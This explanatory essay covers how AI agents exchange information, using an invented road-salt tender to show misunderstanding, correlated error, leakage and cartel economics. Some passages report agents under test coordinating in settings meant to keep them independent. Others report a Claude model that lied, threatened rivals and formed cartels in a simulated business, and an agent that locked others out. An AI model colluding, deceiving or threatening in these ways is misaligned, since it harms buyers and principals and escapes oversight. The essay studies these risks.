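# Information exchange between AI agents: collusion, shared error and limiting messages to what a task needs

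## Why agents exchange information and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on behalf of a person, company or public body, called its principal. It plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. In most agents that businesses now use, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) does the planning, and other software turns its output into actions such as placing an order or changing a price. When several agents work on parts of one job, or do business with one another for different principals, they exchange information because each usually lacks something that another knows. The exchange can also help them work together against a third party, lead them to repeat one another's mistakes, or reveal what their principals wanted kept private.

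A channel is any route by which one agent's information can reach another. Messages are channels, and so are files that two agents can both open and prices that one agent sets and another observes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, similarly treat agents as one system if they can affect what each other does or knows. This breadth matters because two agents can still be connected after someone switches off the messages between them.

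Words such as "negotiate" and "collude" come from human dealings. Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming that the agents understand or intend anything. It makes sense to read them this way throughout this subject, because a pricing program can take part in collusion without any intent.

Much of this is not yet common in practice. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that businesses rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. The main exception is programming tools, where one agent hands parts of a task to helper agents. Trade between agents of different firms is closer than this finding may suggest. The software firm Pactum already provides agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits Walmart sets, though so far people negotiate for the suppliers.

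### Common goals and partly conflicting goals

How freely agents can exchange information without harm depends a good deal on whether they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, counts agents as sharing a goal only if they rank all possible outcomes identically. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves are therefore rivals, while members of a team that wins or loses together share a goal. Shared goals usually arise when a single principal splits a job among several agents, perhaps because the parts have to be done at the same time in different places, or because the whole job would be too complex for one agent.

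In principle, such agents can easily overcome their ignorance if one of them, the leader, announces what it will do and the others adapt their actions to fit. Hammond and colleagues point out that the leader then has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

Most agents that act for different principals have what economists call mixed motives. They gain if the business between them gets done, but they disagree about how to divide the gains. Hammond and colleagues put virtually every real strategic interaction of interest in this category. Information is worth money in these interactions, so an agent may do better by keeping it to itself. The underlying condition is information asymmetry, in which one agent knows something relevant to a joint decision that another does not. In George Akerlof's example, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not.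 If the car is sound, both would be better off if the buyer knew it, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word, so the sale may fall through. A communication channel is therefore not always enough to inform agents with mixed motives, because the recipient also needs a reason to believe the message.

### A tender for road salt

In an invented example, a city buys road salt through a buying agent. At 06:00 on Monday, the weather service warns of ice. The buying agent invites the agents of three suppliers, A, B and C, to bid for the city's three districts and asks for "delivery within 48 hours". It compares the bids and places its orders at 18:00 the same day.

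Supplier A's agent counts the 48 hours from the weather warning, as the city does, and gets a deadline of Wednesday 06:00. Supplier B's agent counts from the order and gets Wednesday 18:00. If the ice comes on Wednesday at 12:00, B could deliver its salt at 17:00, believing it is on time, when it is already too late to be useful to the city. This kind of failure, in which agents act on different readings of the same words, facts or intentions, is called a misunderstanding.

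The damage starts well before Wednesday, because the buying agent compares the prices of two different services as though they were the same. B wins with a lower price that, unlike A's, does not include a night shift. The buying agent cannot see this difference in the bids, since both repeat the phrase "within 48 hours". Reid and colleagues describe failures of this kind between organisations as silent, because each agent carries on with its own interpretation. They warn that a standard form does not reliably prevent such failures, since the two sides can interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently.

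The buying agent fixes this by telling all three suppliers, in one message, that the 48 hours run from the time of the weather warning. The bids then refer to the same service, so the city can compare them. The message contains nothing about prices, stocks or customers, and no supplier has had to contact another.

Suppose the city goes further and opens a group conversation so that the suppliers' agents can settle any remaining questions among themselves. This may clear up a second ambiguity that the city had not noticed. But the conversation has no natural stopping point, and it can lead to at least three things the city would not want.

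The suppliers' agents can divide the city. A takes the north, B the centre and C the south, and each asks a high price outside its own district. The city still receives three bids for every district, but only one is a serious offer. This is collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation between agents at someone else's expense. It is explicit if the agents communicate about it, and tacit if they only observe one another's actions. Tacit collusion could arise here if the city publishes every winning bid and each supplier's agent gradually learns to avoid the districts where another always bids low. Closing the group conversation would stop only the explicit kind. Hammond and colleagues caution that the distinction may break down for agents that communicate in forms very different from human ones. They also note that it may be hard to speak of intent at all for simple systems, which is a problem for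 laws that require an agreement.

The agents can also all be wrong together without anyone intending harm. Suppose A's agent shares a forecast of a mild winter with the agents of B and C, which adopt it, and all three suppliers plan for small stocks. When the buying agent asks each of them how much salt the city will need this season, it gets three similar answers and takes the agreement as confirmation, although all three answers rest on the same forecast. If the forecast is wrong, every supplier runs short in the same week. The tendency of agents to be wrong on the same questions is called correlated error, and it makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems. Three agents built on the same language model may also make the same mistake without ever having been in contact, and a city may have no way of knowing that they share a model. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation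 can neither choose nor see which model another firm's agent uses, unless the agreement between the two organisations requires disclosure.

An agent can also give away information while being helpful. Suppose someone in the conversation asks whether B can deliver by Wednesday morning. "Yes, up to 300 tonnes" would be a complete answer, but B's agent explains that B has 900 tonnes in store and has promised 600 of them to the airport. A and C now know B's stock, the name of another customer and that B cannot compete for a large district this week. They can raise their prices there without any agreement to do so. Leakage is what a recipient or an observer can infer from messages beyond what the task's output already reveals. The definition excludes what the output reveals because more careful messages could not prevent it. For example, if the city announces that B won the centre at a certain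 price, everyone learns something about B from the result of the tender.

An agent can also leak information gradually. If B's agent turns down every request above 300 tonnes, a patient rival can work out the limit. Reid and colleagues regard this as the harder part of the problem because disclosure builds up over many messages and through patterns of refusal and concession, so checking each message separately offers only partial protection.

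### Where the question comes from

Hammond and colleagues (2025) classify the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with mixed motives where another outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as between competitors in a market.

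The misunderstanding over the 48 hours does not fit any of these perfectly. The city and supplier B disagree about price, so their goals are not identical, but both want salt on the road before the ice and neither gains from a quarrel over the contract. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases, since they hold that miscoordination can occur wherever the common interest is substantial. Misunderstanding is also a narrower idea than miscoordination, because agents may miscoordinate without misreading anything if they had no time to confer.

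Seven risk factors make the three failures more likely, and three of them directly concern information exchange. The first is information asymmetries, which were mentioned earlier. The second is network effects, which are changes in a group's behaviour caused by how its members are connected. Examples include an error that spreads from agent to agent and a weakness shared by agents built on one model. The third is selection pressures, which determine which kinds of agent survive and multiply. The other four are runaway feedback between adapting systems, the difficulty of making believable promises, new openings for attack, and goals or abilities that only the group has.

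In this scheme information asymmetry contributes to miscoordination, deception and conflict, but the road-salt tender suggests that reducing it can also do harm. The reason can be inferred from the taxonomy itself. Agents with a common goal can coordinate if one announces its plan and the others follow. Against the city, the three suppliers have something close to a common goal, namely high prices, so an announcement such as "I will bid for the north" would help them run a cartel. The city is protected because A does not know what B is about to bid, and it loses that protection if A finds out.

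Information asymmetry therefore concerns a particular fact and particular agents, so it cannot be adjusted for the whole group at once. In the same tender, the city needs the suppliers to know when the 48 hours begin but not to know one another's bids, and a single open conversation cannot meet both requirements. The general trade-off is that too little exchange leaves agents acting on different readings of their task, while exchanging more than the task requires gives them opportunities to collude, to err together and to disclose what their principals wanted kept private.

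Better models will probably not solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals, and they think greater ability may make the results worse. This is a forecast, but the logic is hard to fault, since an agent that can explain itself more clearly to a customer can also do so to a competitor.

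Events in 2026 gave the question some urgency. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) discusses two cases in which agents under test coordinated in settings meant to keep them independent. An agent that readily takes direction from other agents is useful as a helper on a large job but is also easy to draw into a group's unsanctioned project, so he does not conclude that developers should simply train agents not to cooperate. Training agents to resist one another can also cause problems. When Anthropic trained its model Claude to withstand hostile agents, among other changes, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated vending business. Anderson admits that some of his reading of the incidents is speculative while investigations continue, and a simulated business is very different from a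 city's tender. The cartels are still relevant because the training was supposed to make the model harder to exploit, and nobody had asked it to find partners.

Whoever sets limits on exchange therefore also has to watch the selection policy, the rule by which developers, users or a training process decide which agents to keep, copy or reward. Supplier A might try several versions of its bidding agent over a winter and keep the one that earned the most. If that version earned the most because it had reached an understanding with B's agent about the northern district, A has selected for collusion and may never find out.

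## How exchange resolves misunderstandings

One message from the city's buying agent settled when the 48 hours began. This misunderstanding was easy to resolve because it came from a phrase that every agent could see. Messages can also supply a fact that another agent lacks, or explain an agent's goal and next action. Misunderstandings of these kinds are harder to resolve because the agent that needs the message may have no sign that it should ask.

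Researchers test the exchange of missing facts with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone in the group knows favour the wrong option and the facts only individual members hold favour the right one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test on groups of four agents, all running on the same Claude model, which discussed and then voted on choices such as which property to buy. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models did so in 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) cites a similar gap from HiddenBench, an earlier test of 15 large language models (LLMs), in which groups with divided facts scored 30.1% and one agent with all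 the facts scored 80.7%. Most groups therefore gain much less from exchange in such tasks than they could.

Anthropic asked three copies of a model to move the same program to a new programming language, giving each copy a different language and not mentioning the other copies. The agents soon mistook the changes that kept undoing their work for deliberate obstruction and began to work against one another. In some runs they eventually recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, explained their own, agreed on a truce and asked for a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Messages corrected the agents' belief that the others were hostile, but could not remove the conflict, because the program could not be in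 three languages at once.

### A repair, step by step

Supplier B's agent could have cleared up what "48 hours" meant itself. It could have noticed the ambiguity by working out its plan under each reading. B would need a night shift to meet a deadline of Wednesday 06:00, but not one of Wednesday 18:00. If both readings had led to the same plan, the agent would not have needed to clarify the phrase.

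It then asks the buying agent which of the two times applies. The question should name both, because a city that has thought of only one reading would simply answer yes to "Do you mean within 48 hours?" The buying agent sends its answer to all three suppliers, so that none of them bids with better information than the others. B's agent then restates the answer to the city as its own commitment that the salt will be in the depot by Wednesday 06:00. This is the city's only chance to see how B understood the answer before it matters, and repeating "within 48 hours" would hide the misreading again. If the city does not object, B's agent acts on the answer and adds the night shift to its price.

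### Three requirements for a useful message

Chu and Shen divide successful communication into three requirements. The format must preserve the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant part (selection), and the recipient must use it correctly (utilisation). They built small artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly, so they could tell which requirement had failed. The agents' models were open and modest in size: two versions of Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters) and a small Gemma 4 model.

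In their example of an insufficient format, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered on a cable, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely. If the agents report only how probable a match is, both report 50% whatever they have seen, and the recipient learns nothing. If they report the types instead, the recipient can tell whether the cable matches the order.

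Chu and Shen measure this loss with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to what actually happened. The reporting loss is the lowest expected penalty when agents share perfectly accurate probabilities, minus the lowest expected penalty when all the underlying evidence is available. It equals I(Y; U | S, P*), the information that the private evidence U still holds about the outcome Y once the recipient has the shared information S and the reports P*. For the connectors, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which is the entire uncertainty of a coin toss. In a fuller version of the task that added capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Both Qwen models had stated their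 probabilities exactly right, so the errors came entirely from sharing probabilities instead of facts. Across nine variants of another task, the larger Qwen model's observed penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss.

Exchanging probabilities is enough when each agent's private evidence is independent of the others', given the true state and the shared information. The recipient multiplies the agents' odds together, then divides by the shared information's odds once for every agent after the first. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds of a machine fault at 3 to 1, and each of three agents also has a private sensor, 70% reliable, that indicates a fault. Each agent then reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. With this correction, both Qwen models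 recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

The selection test used a service manual. One agent had a table of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knew which code had come up. If the table holder speaks without knowing the code, it has to send enough to answer any question, so its message grows with the table. If the other agent asks first, six bits are enough to name one of 64 codes, and the reply takes one more. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases with both Qwen models. Sending as many entries as would fit, in order, gave the right answer in 74. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods gave the right answer in all 100 cases.

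Asking lost its advantage for tables of this size when a program packed the whole table into a code short enough to fit the allowance. A compact message can still be hard to use. Given a complete packed table of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much text for reasoning.

Most of the other failures arose before the recipient had anything to read. Gemma's agent failed to send the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first did slightly worse than sending entries unasked (35 correct against 37). Gemma was right in all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry arrived. When the models chose entries to send without knowing the code, they sent fewer than would fit, and the needed one arrived in only 10 of 100 cases for the smaller Qwen and 19 of 100 for the larger. In discussions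 about the cable order, the first speaker had too little space, with a guideline of two facts when three mattered, and every wrong answer followed a missing fact.

These tasks are well-defined and the models are small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about stronger systems. The reporting loss applies to stronger systems too, because it depends on the format and the task, and no model can recover information that the format leaves out.

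### Beliefs and proposed actions in place of evidence

Agents cannot always send what they have seen, because it may be too long or in a form the recipient cannot interpret. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares two short substitutes: the action an agent currently favours and the probabilities it assigns to all possible actions.

The first result is that agents can convey more by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging actions. The proof uses a task in which the right answer is 0 or 1 and depends on a series of hidden bits. In a version with three bits, Alice sees the first and third and Bob sees the second. The first bit moves the probability of "1" from 0.50 to 0.70 or 0.30. The second moves it by a further 0.15 and the third by 0.10, in directions that also depend on the earlier bits. Suppose the first bit gives 0.70, so Alice proposes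 "1". Combined with her proposal, Bob's bit gives 0.85 or 0.55. He proposes "1" in both cases, so Alice never learns his bit, however many proposals they exchange. If he states 0.55 instead, she can add her third bit and arrive at 0.65 or 0.45, and at 0.45 the better answer is "0". Agents that exchange only actions choose the less likely answer in a quarter of all cases in this task.

In Shi and colleagues' task, each possible history of evidence produces a different probability, so Alice can work out from Bob's figure what he must have seen. Probabilities were useless in the connector example because every history there produces 50%.

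A probability is also useful only if the recipient can rely on it. Shi and colleagues require probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that actions given a 70% chance are correct about 70% of the time. In a conversation, this should hold whatever the previous speaker forecast, because agents tend to drift towards what they have just heard. When models report distorted figures, a small program can learn from past exchanges with known answers how to correct each figure based on the message before it.

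In the main experiment, two agents each saw half of a six-by-six maze and took turns for four rounds to choose the next move. Small networks trained on the task did better with probabilities than with proposed moves. Of four OpenAI models that received only instructions, three did no better with stated probabilities, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better. The average success rate was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with raw ones.

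That gain somewhat overstates the value of the correction program, because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that only overruled "up" and "left" did about as well as the program. With GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule. The program also needed 100 practice mazes with known solutions, which a buying agent in a one-off tender would not have.

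Longer messages did not help. When Shi and colleagues passed on each agent's full response, the two models they tested solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map, so the recipients' difficulty was apparently in extracting what they needed from the other agent's text.

### What agents send when nobody restricts them

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, studied the content of agents' messages. They ran 4,133 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and code through five common arrangements of three agents, with two Qwen2.5 models, and collected 41,330 conversations. Two people read a sample and identified five kinds of content: an answer, reasoning, a check of the reasoning, a reference to another agent's message, and a statement that nothing has changed. A language model then labelled the rest.

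Agents mostly exchanged answers and the reasoning behind them, and rarely checked what they received unless one of them was assigned to criticise. Checks appeared in about 30–44% of messages in debates, which assign that role, but in fewer than 10% where agents simply revised their answers after reading everyone else's.

Chun and Ahmed tested which content mattered by removing one kind at a time. Removing answers often raised accuracy, by up to about 17 percentage points, perhaps because agents copy answers they have seen. The evidence on reasoning is weaker than they suggest. They write that removing it consistently lowers accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points in one arrangement and raised it by 18 in another, and most of the average changes were within two points of zero.

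They then required agents to include reasoning, a check and a reference to earlier messages, and returned any message that lacked them. Their main result, recovery of up to 86% of failed cases, covers questions that the system had answered correctly before anything was removed, so the rule largely undid the effect of the removal. For questions that failed both before and after the removal, average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%.

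All the agents in this study saw the same question, so their messages could not supply missing facts. The messages could at best help each agent make better use of what it already had. Such discussion can also make answers worse.

### What a network of agents cannot add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a network of agents cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision maker that holds all the evidence that entered the network. In their model, each agent receives messages, may observe something of its own and passes a message on, until the last one acts. The ideal decision maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The network's final action depends only on the evidence and on chance, so the decision maker could simulate the network and copy its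 action, or choose a better one. Adding a planner, a critic and a reviewer without new evidence therefore cannot lower the smallest achievable loss.

The network does worse if messages omit relevant information. Ao and colleagues show that the loss from compressing a message equals the average distance between what the recipient would have believed with all the evidence and what it believes after the message. How distance is measured depends on how forecasts are scored. With the logarithmic score, the loss is the information about the outcome that the message left out, which is the quantity behind Chu and Shen's reporting loss. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, the loss is the average squared difference between the two beliefs.

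Suppose a weather agent's evidence puts the chance of ice at 90% half the time and 30% the other half, but the agent only ever reports "some risk". The buying agent's best estimate is then 60%, which is off by 0.3 in either case. The vague message therefore worsens the expected Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.15 with the full evidence to 0.24.

Ao and colleagues also measured the loss on 200 multiple-choice exam questions. A single agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, answered 90.7% correctly. In chains where each later agent saw only the previous agent's message and never the question, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents and 22.5% with five, slightly worse than guessing. On 50 of the questions, a chain of three agents answered 75.2% correctly when they passed on four probabilities, compared with 58.1% when they passed on prose. Hiding the question isolates the effect of relaying,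 but few real systems do this, so the loss is probably smaller in ordinary use.

New evidence can raise accuracy above the single agent's, as the theorem allows. On questions about 200 invented entities, a tool for looking them up raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. Access to Wikipedia did not help with the exam questions, most of which the model could already answer.

Anthropic ran a search for security flaws on 15 open-source projects, and the results fit the same explanation. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from looking in more places, although the forum helped its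 members to specialise.

The theorem ignores computing effort, and a real model is not an ideal reasoner, so a second agent may well catch an error that the first one made with the same evidence. The theorem shows only that the exchange itself cannot create information.

### When a question is worth its cost

Agents that asked about every possible ambiguity would never finish a tender. An agent should ask when p × L > c, where p is the chance of misreading, L the loss from misreading and c the loss from sending the message. If L is 50 for a misread deadline and c is 2, asking is worthwhile when the chance of misreading is above 4%. The expected loss from not asking is 15 at a 30% chance, but only 1 at a 2% chance. Ao and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for human review. Passing a case to a reviewer is worthwhile when the expected loss from acting exceeds the expected loss from review,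 which includes delay and the reviewer's mistakes.

The simple rule assumes that a question always clears up the matter. If it does so only some of the time, the benefit shrinks in proportion. Gemma's question arrived in 18 of 50 exchanges (36%), which would raise the break-even point in the example from 4% to about 11%. The work of producing and reading a message also counts against sending it. When the larger Qwen agents in Chu and Shen's manual task asked first, they sent each other fewer than half as many tokens as when they sent entries unasked, but used 2.6 times as many for processing. Between rivals, the calculation would also have to include any information the question reveals.

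The chance of misreading, p, is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because the agent has to judge how likely it is to be wrong about something that seems clear to it. When agents spoke in turn, the smaller Qwen model made 18 errors, all in cases where the question never reached the final agent. The final agent answered with complete certainty in 17 of them. An agent that certain would set p close to zero and never ask.

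The agent that could ask may also not be the one that bears the damage. Suppose supplier B would pay a penalty of only 10 for late salt, while the city would lose 50. At a 10% chance of misreading, the city's expected loss is 5, so it would want B to ask. But B's expected loss is only 1, less than the 2 that asking costs, so B doesn't ask. The city can raise the penalty or remove the ambiguity beforehand.

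### When agents have reasons to hold back

B's silence about the deadline harms B a little and the city a lot, but B has no reason to hide it. An agent can, however, profit from withholding or distorting information about prices, costs and quality, even if both sides would gain from honesty. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the source of the used-car example, George Akerlof showed how hidden information about quality can drive good cars out of the market. Buyers who can't judge a car's quality offer a price for the average car. The owners of the best cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and the next offer. This may continue until only the worst cars remain.

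Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a seller who alone knows its cost and a buyer who alone knows what the goods are worth to it. The result holds when neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, both take part voluntarily and look after their own interests, and nobody outside pays a subsidy. This is because a seller can gain by exaggerating its cost a little. It earns more whenever the deal still goes through, and it loses the deal only when there was little to gain.

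Suppose the supplier's cost and the city's value for an extra load of salt are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so a load that costs 50 and is worth 60 goes unsold. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Negotiating more skillfully does not remove this loss, since the proof already assumes that both sides play perfectly. If everyone knows from the start that the load is worth more than it costs, no worthwhile deal is lost, because a fixed price in between will suit both sides.

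Voluntary disclosure works much better when the recipient can verify what it hears. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who may stay silent but cannot lie. For example, four suppliers might have records of punctual delivery that make their service worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to the city. If all stay silent, the city offers the average, 70. The two best suppliers can get more by showing their records. The city then infers that a silent supplier is one of the other two and lowers its offer to 50, so the supplier worth 60 shows its record as well. Even if the last supplier stays silent, the city can infer that its service is worth 40.

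The argument depends on several conditions, any of which can fail. If proving a record costs 15, the supplier worth 60 would keep only 45 by disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent and receive 50. If some suppliers keep no records, a bad supplier can stay silent and pass for one of them. The buyer must also know what the supplier wants it to believe and be suspicious of silence.

We can't assume that language models will be suspicious, since they mostly learn to be helpful to whoever addresses them. Anthropic tested a related ability by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but it could have found the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly at higher rates of lying, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Drawing the right conclusion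 from a missing report is a different ability, since the agent then has nothing to compare.

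## How exchange makes collusion possible

Suppliers that hide their costs and stocks from the city may willingly share them with one another. Three suppliers that divide the districts among themselves earn more than they would by competing, but each could earn even more by secretly undercutting the other two. To sustain the cartel, they must agree on terms, detect cheating and punish it. These tasks require different information, so a limit on exchange can obstruct one without affecting the others.

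Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that rival firms want to collude and asked what prevents them. He argued that colluding firms must police their agreement, and can do so only to the extent that each can find out what the others actually charge.

### Agreeing on terms

Stigler points out that a cartel seeking the greatest joint profit usually needs a schedule of prices rather than one high price, because orders differ in size, urgency and cost. The salt suppliers would have to agree on who gets which district, how high the other two should bid there, and what happens if the city merges two districts.

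Firms find it hard to settle such terms without communicating because so many different terms would work. In theory, firms that expect to meet again indefinitely and care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome between full competition and full collusion, including very unequal ones. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, conclude that statements about future intentions matter most before firms have reached an understanding, and data about past behaviour matter most afterwards. For example, a supplier's message "I will bid for the north" helps the suppliers find an arrangement, after which messages such as "I sold 300 tonnes in the north last month" help them check that everyone is keeping to it.

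*A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that have never discussed how to coordinate their prices. Every firm knows that the others will at least match a price rise, but none knows who should lead or how high to go. Prices in the model settle below the best level the firms could have sustained together, so the lack of communication reduces the harm to customers but doesn't remove it.

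### Noticing cheating

Suppose the city holds a tender every month. A supplier that keeps to its own district earns C = 10 per round. If it instead bids just below the agreed prices in every district, it wins all three and earns D = 30 per round until the others notice. The suppliers then return permanently to competing, and each earns N = 2 per round.

Whether cheating is profitable depends on how much the suppliers value later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that there will be no next round.

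Colluding for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). If the others take L rounds to notice, undercutting is worth D(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) for those rounds plus δ^L × N/(1 − δ) for all the rounds after them. Colluding is at least as good if C ≥ D(1 − δ^L) + δ^L × N, which rearranges to:

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

In the salt example, the right-hand side is 20/28, or about 0.71. If the others notice undercutting after one round, a discount factor of 0.71 is enough for collusion to hold. If they need two rounds, δ² must reach 0.71, so δ must be at least 0.85. For suppliers with a discount factor of 0.8, colluding is worth 50 each. Undercutting is worth 38 if the others notice after one round and about 60 if they notice after two, so these suppliers would collude if detection takes one round but compete if it takes two.

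Publishing the results can make that difference. If the city names each month's winners, everyone knows at once that B has taken the north. If it publishes nothing and orders salt only when it expects ice, A may blame mild weather for a month without orders and suspect B only after a second one. Sharing prices promptly therefore makes collusion easier, no matter who shares them.

Overgaard and Møllgaard derive the same condition and a second one for cheating that might never be noticed. If the others notice each act of undercutting with probability q, collusion holds when δ ≥ (D − C)/((D − C) + q(C − N)). At q = 0.5, the salt suppliers would need a discount factor of at least 0.83 instead of 0.71.

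Collusion is also harder to sustain with more members. If six suppliers share the city, each might earn 5 from colluding and 1 from competing, while one that cheats could still win the whole city and earn 30. The threshold then rises to 25/29, or 0.86, even if the others notice after one round.

The condition shows only that collusion can hold, and taken literally it makes cartels look easier to sustain than they are. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.99, so the suppliers could in theory keep colluding even if cheating went unnoticed for more than three years. A discount factor as low as 0.8 makes sense mainly when the tender may end or a new supplier may arrive. The derivation also assumes that the suppliers have already agreed on terms and that, once they notice something, they are sure what it was.

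Real firms often have to guess whether a rival is secretly cutting prices. Stigler expected them to look for customers who move to a rival without an obvious reason. A seller that gives secret discounts to many small customers is likely to be found out, because even if each discount has only a 1% chance of being discovered by a rival, the chance that at least one of 100 is discovered is 63%. Discounts to large buyers are easier to keep secret, except when the buyer is a government that opens sealed bids in public, with every bidder's name and price. Stigler considered this the ideal way to detect price cuts, so a city that publishes all its bids to show that it is honest also helps a cartel catch members who undercut the agreed price.

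Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that cannot tell cheating from bad luck. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if demand is weak or if another firm has secretly sold too much. When the price drops below a set level, the firms compete for a fixed time and then go back to colluding. In the model nobody ever cheats and every price war follows a drop in demand, but the price wars are still necessary because cheating would be profitable if the firms did not respond to low prices. It follows that suppliers could use figures containing no prices to sustain collusion. For example, official data on how much salt each district spread last month would let A distinguish mild weather from an undercut.

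Claims that nobody can check may still help firms collude. *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, studies firms that see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. When all the firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. Secret undercutting weakens this correlation, so a firm that undercuts can no longer guess its rivals' sales well. If the firms regularly report their sales to one another and treat a mismatch as a sign of cheating, the undercutting firm can lie but does not know which figure will match. Awaya and Krishna prove that, under certain conditions, such communication allows almost perfect collusion where firms with the same discount factor could not come close to it without communicating.

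### Punishing the cheat

If supplier A catches supplier B cheating, A can punish B by bidding low, but this costs A money too. The threat works only if B expects A to carry it out. In laboratory games, *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective kind of message for sustaining collusion, though promises to collude also helped. When players could send only a restricted set of messages, they made no credible threats, even though the set included threats of punishment. Players colluded better when they had a chance to renegotiate. Some theories predict the opposite, because partners who can talk after a breach will be tempted to forgive it.

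Collusion is also easier to sustain when the suppliers know who cheated. If A knows that B cheated, A can bid low only in B's district rather than in C's as well. Suppose this reduces B's profit after detection from 2 to 0. The threshold then falls from 0.71 to 20/30, or 0.67. An industry average would show A only that someone had cut prices, so A would have to punish everyone or nobody.

### When authorities publish prices

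The Danish market for ready-mixed concrete was close to a natural test of this theory. Sellers had public list prices but gave large confidential discounts, and the competition authority believed that customers could bargain better if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices of two grades of concrete from 18 named production sites, roughly once a quarter. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices of these grades then rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Prices of different firms in the same area also moved closer together. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

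The market suited collusion in most respects. A lorry can carry fresh concrete only about twenty miles, so fewer than five sites can usually serve a given customer, and new firms rarely appear. The main obstacle was that sellers could not easily detect each other's price cuts. Stigler had named construction as an industry with this problem, because its large buyers constantly change. The official newsletter gave the concrete sellers a way to detect those cuts.

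Albaek and colleagues considered whether the price rise had ordinary causes. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But output was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more with less than half its capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose most around Aarhus, where the published sites had nearly the whole local market, and much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the sites.

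This pattern is hard to explain without publication, though the price data begin in January 1994 and don't show how prices moved before then. The average price of all concrete did not rise in the same way, which suggests publication was responsible. But some sellers may also have moved their discounts to grades whose prices the authority did not publish, in which case customers lost less than the figures imply.

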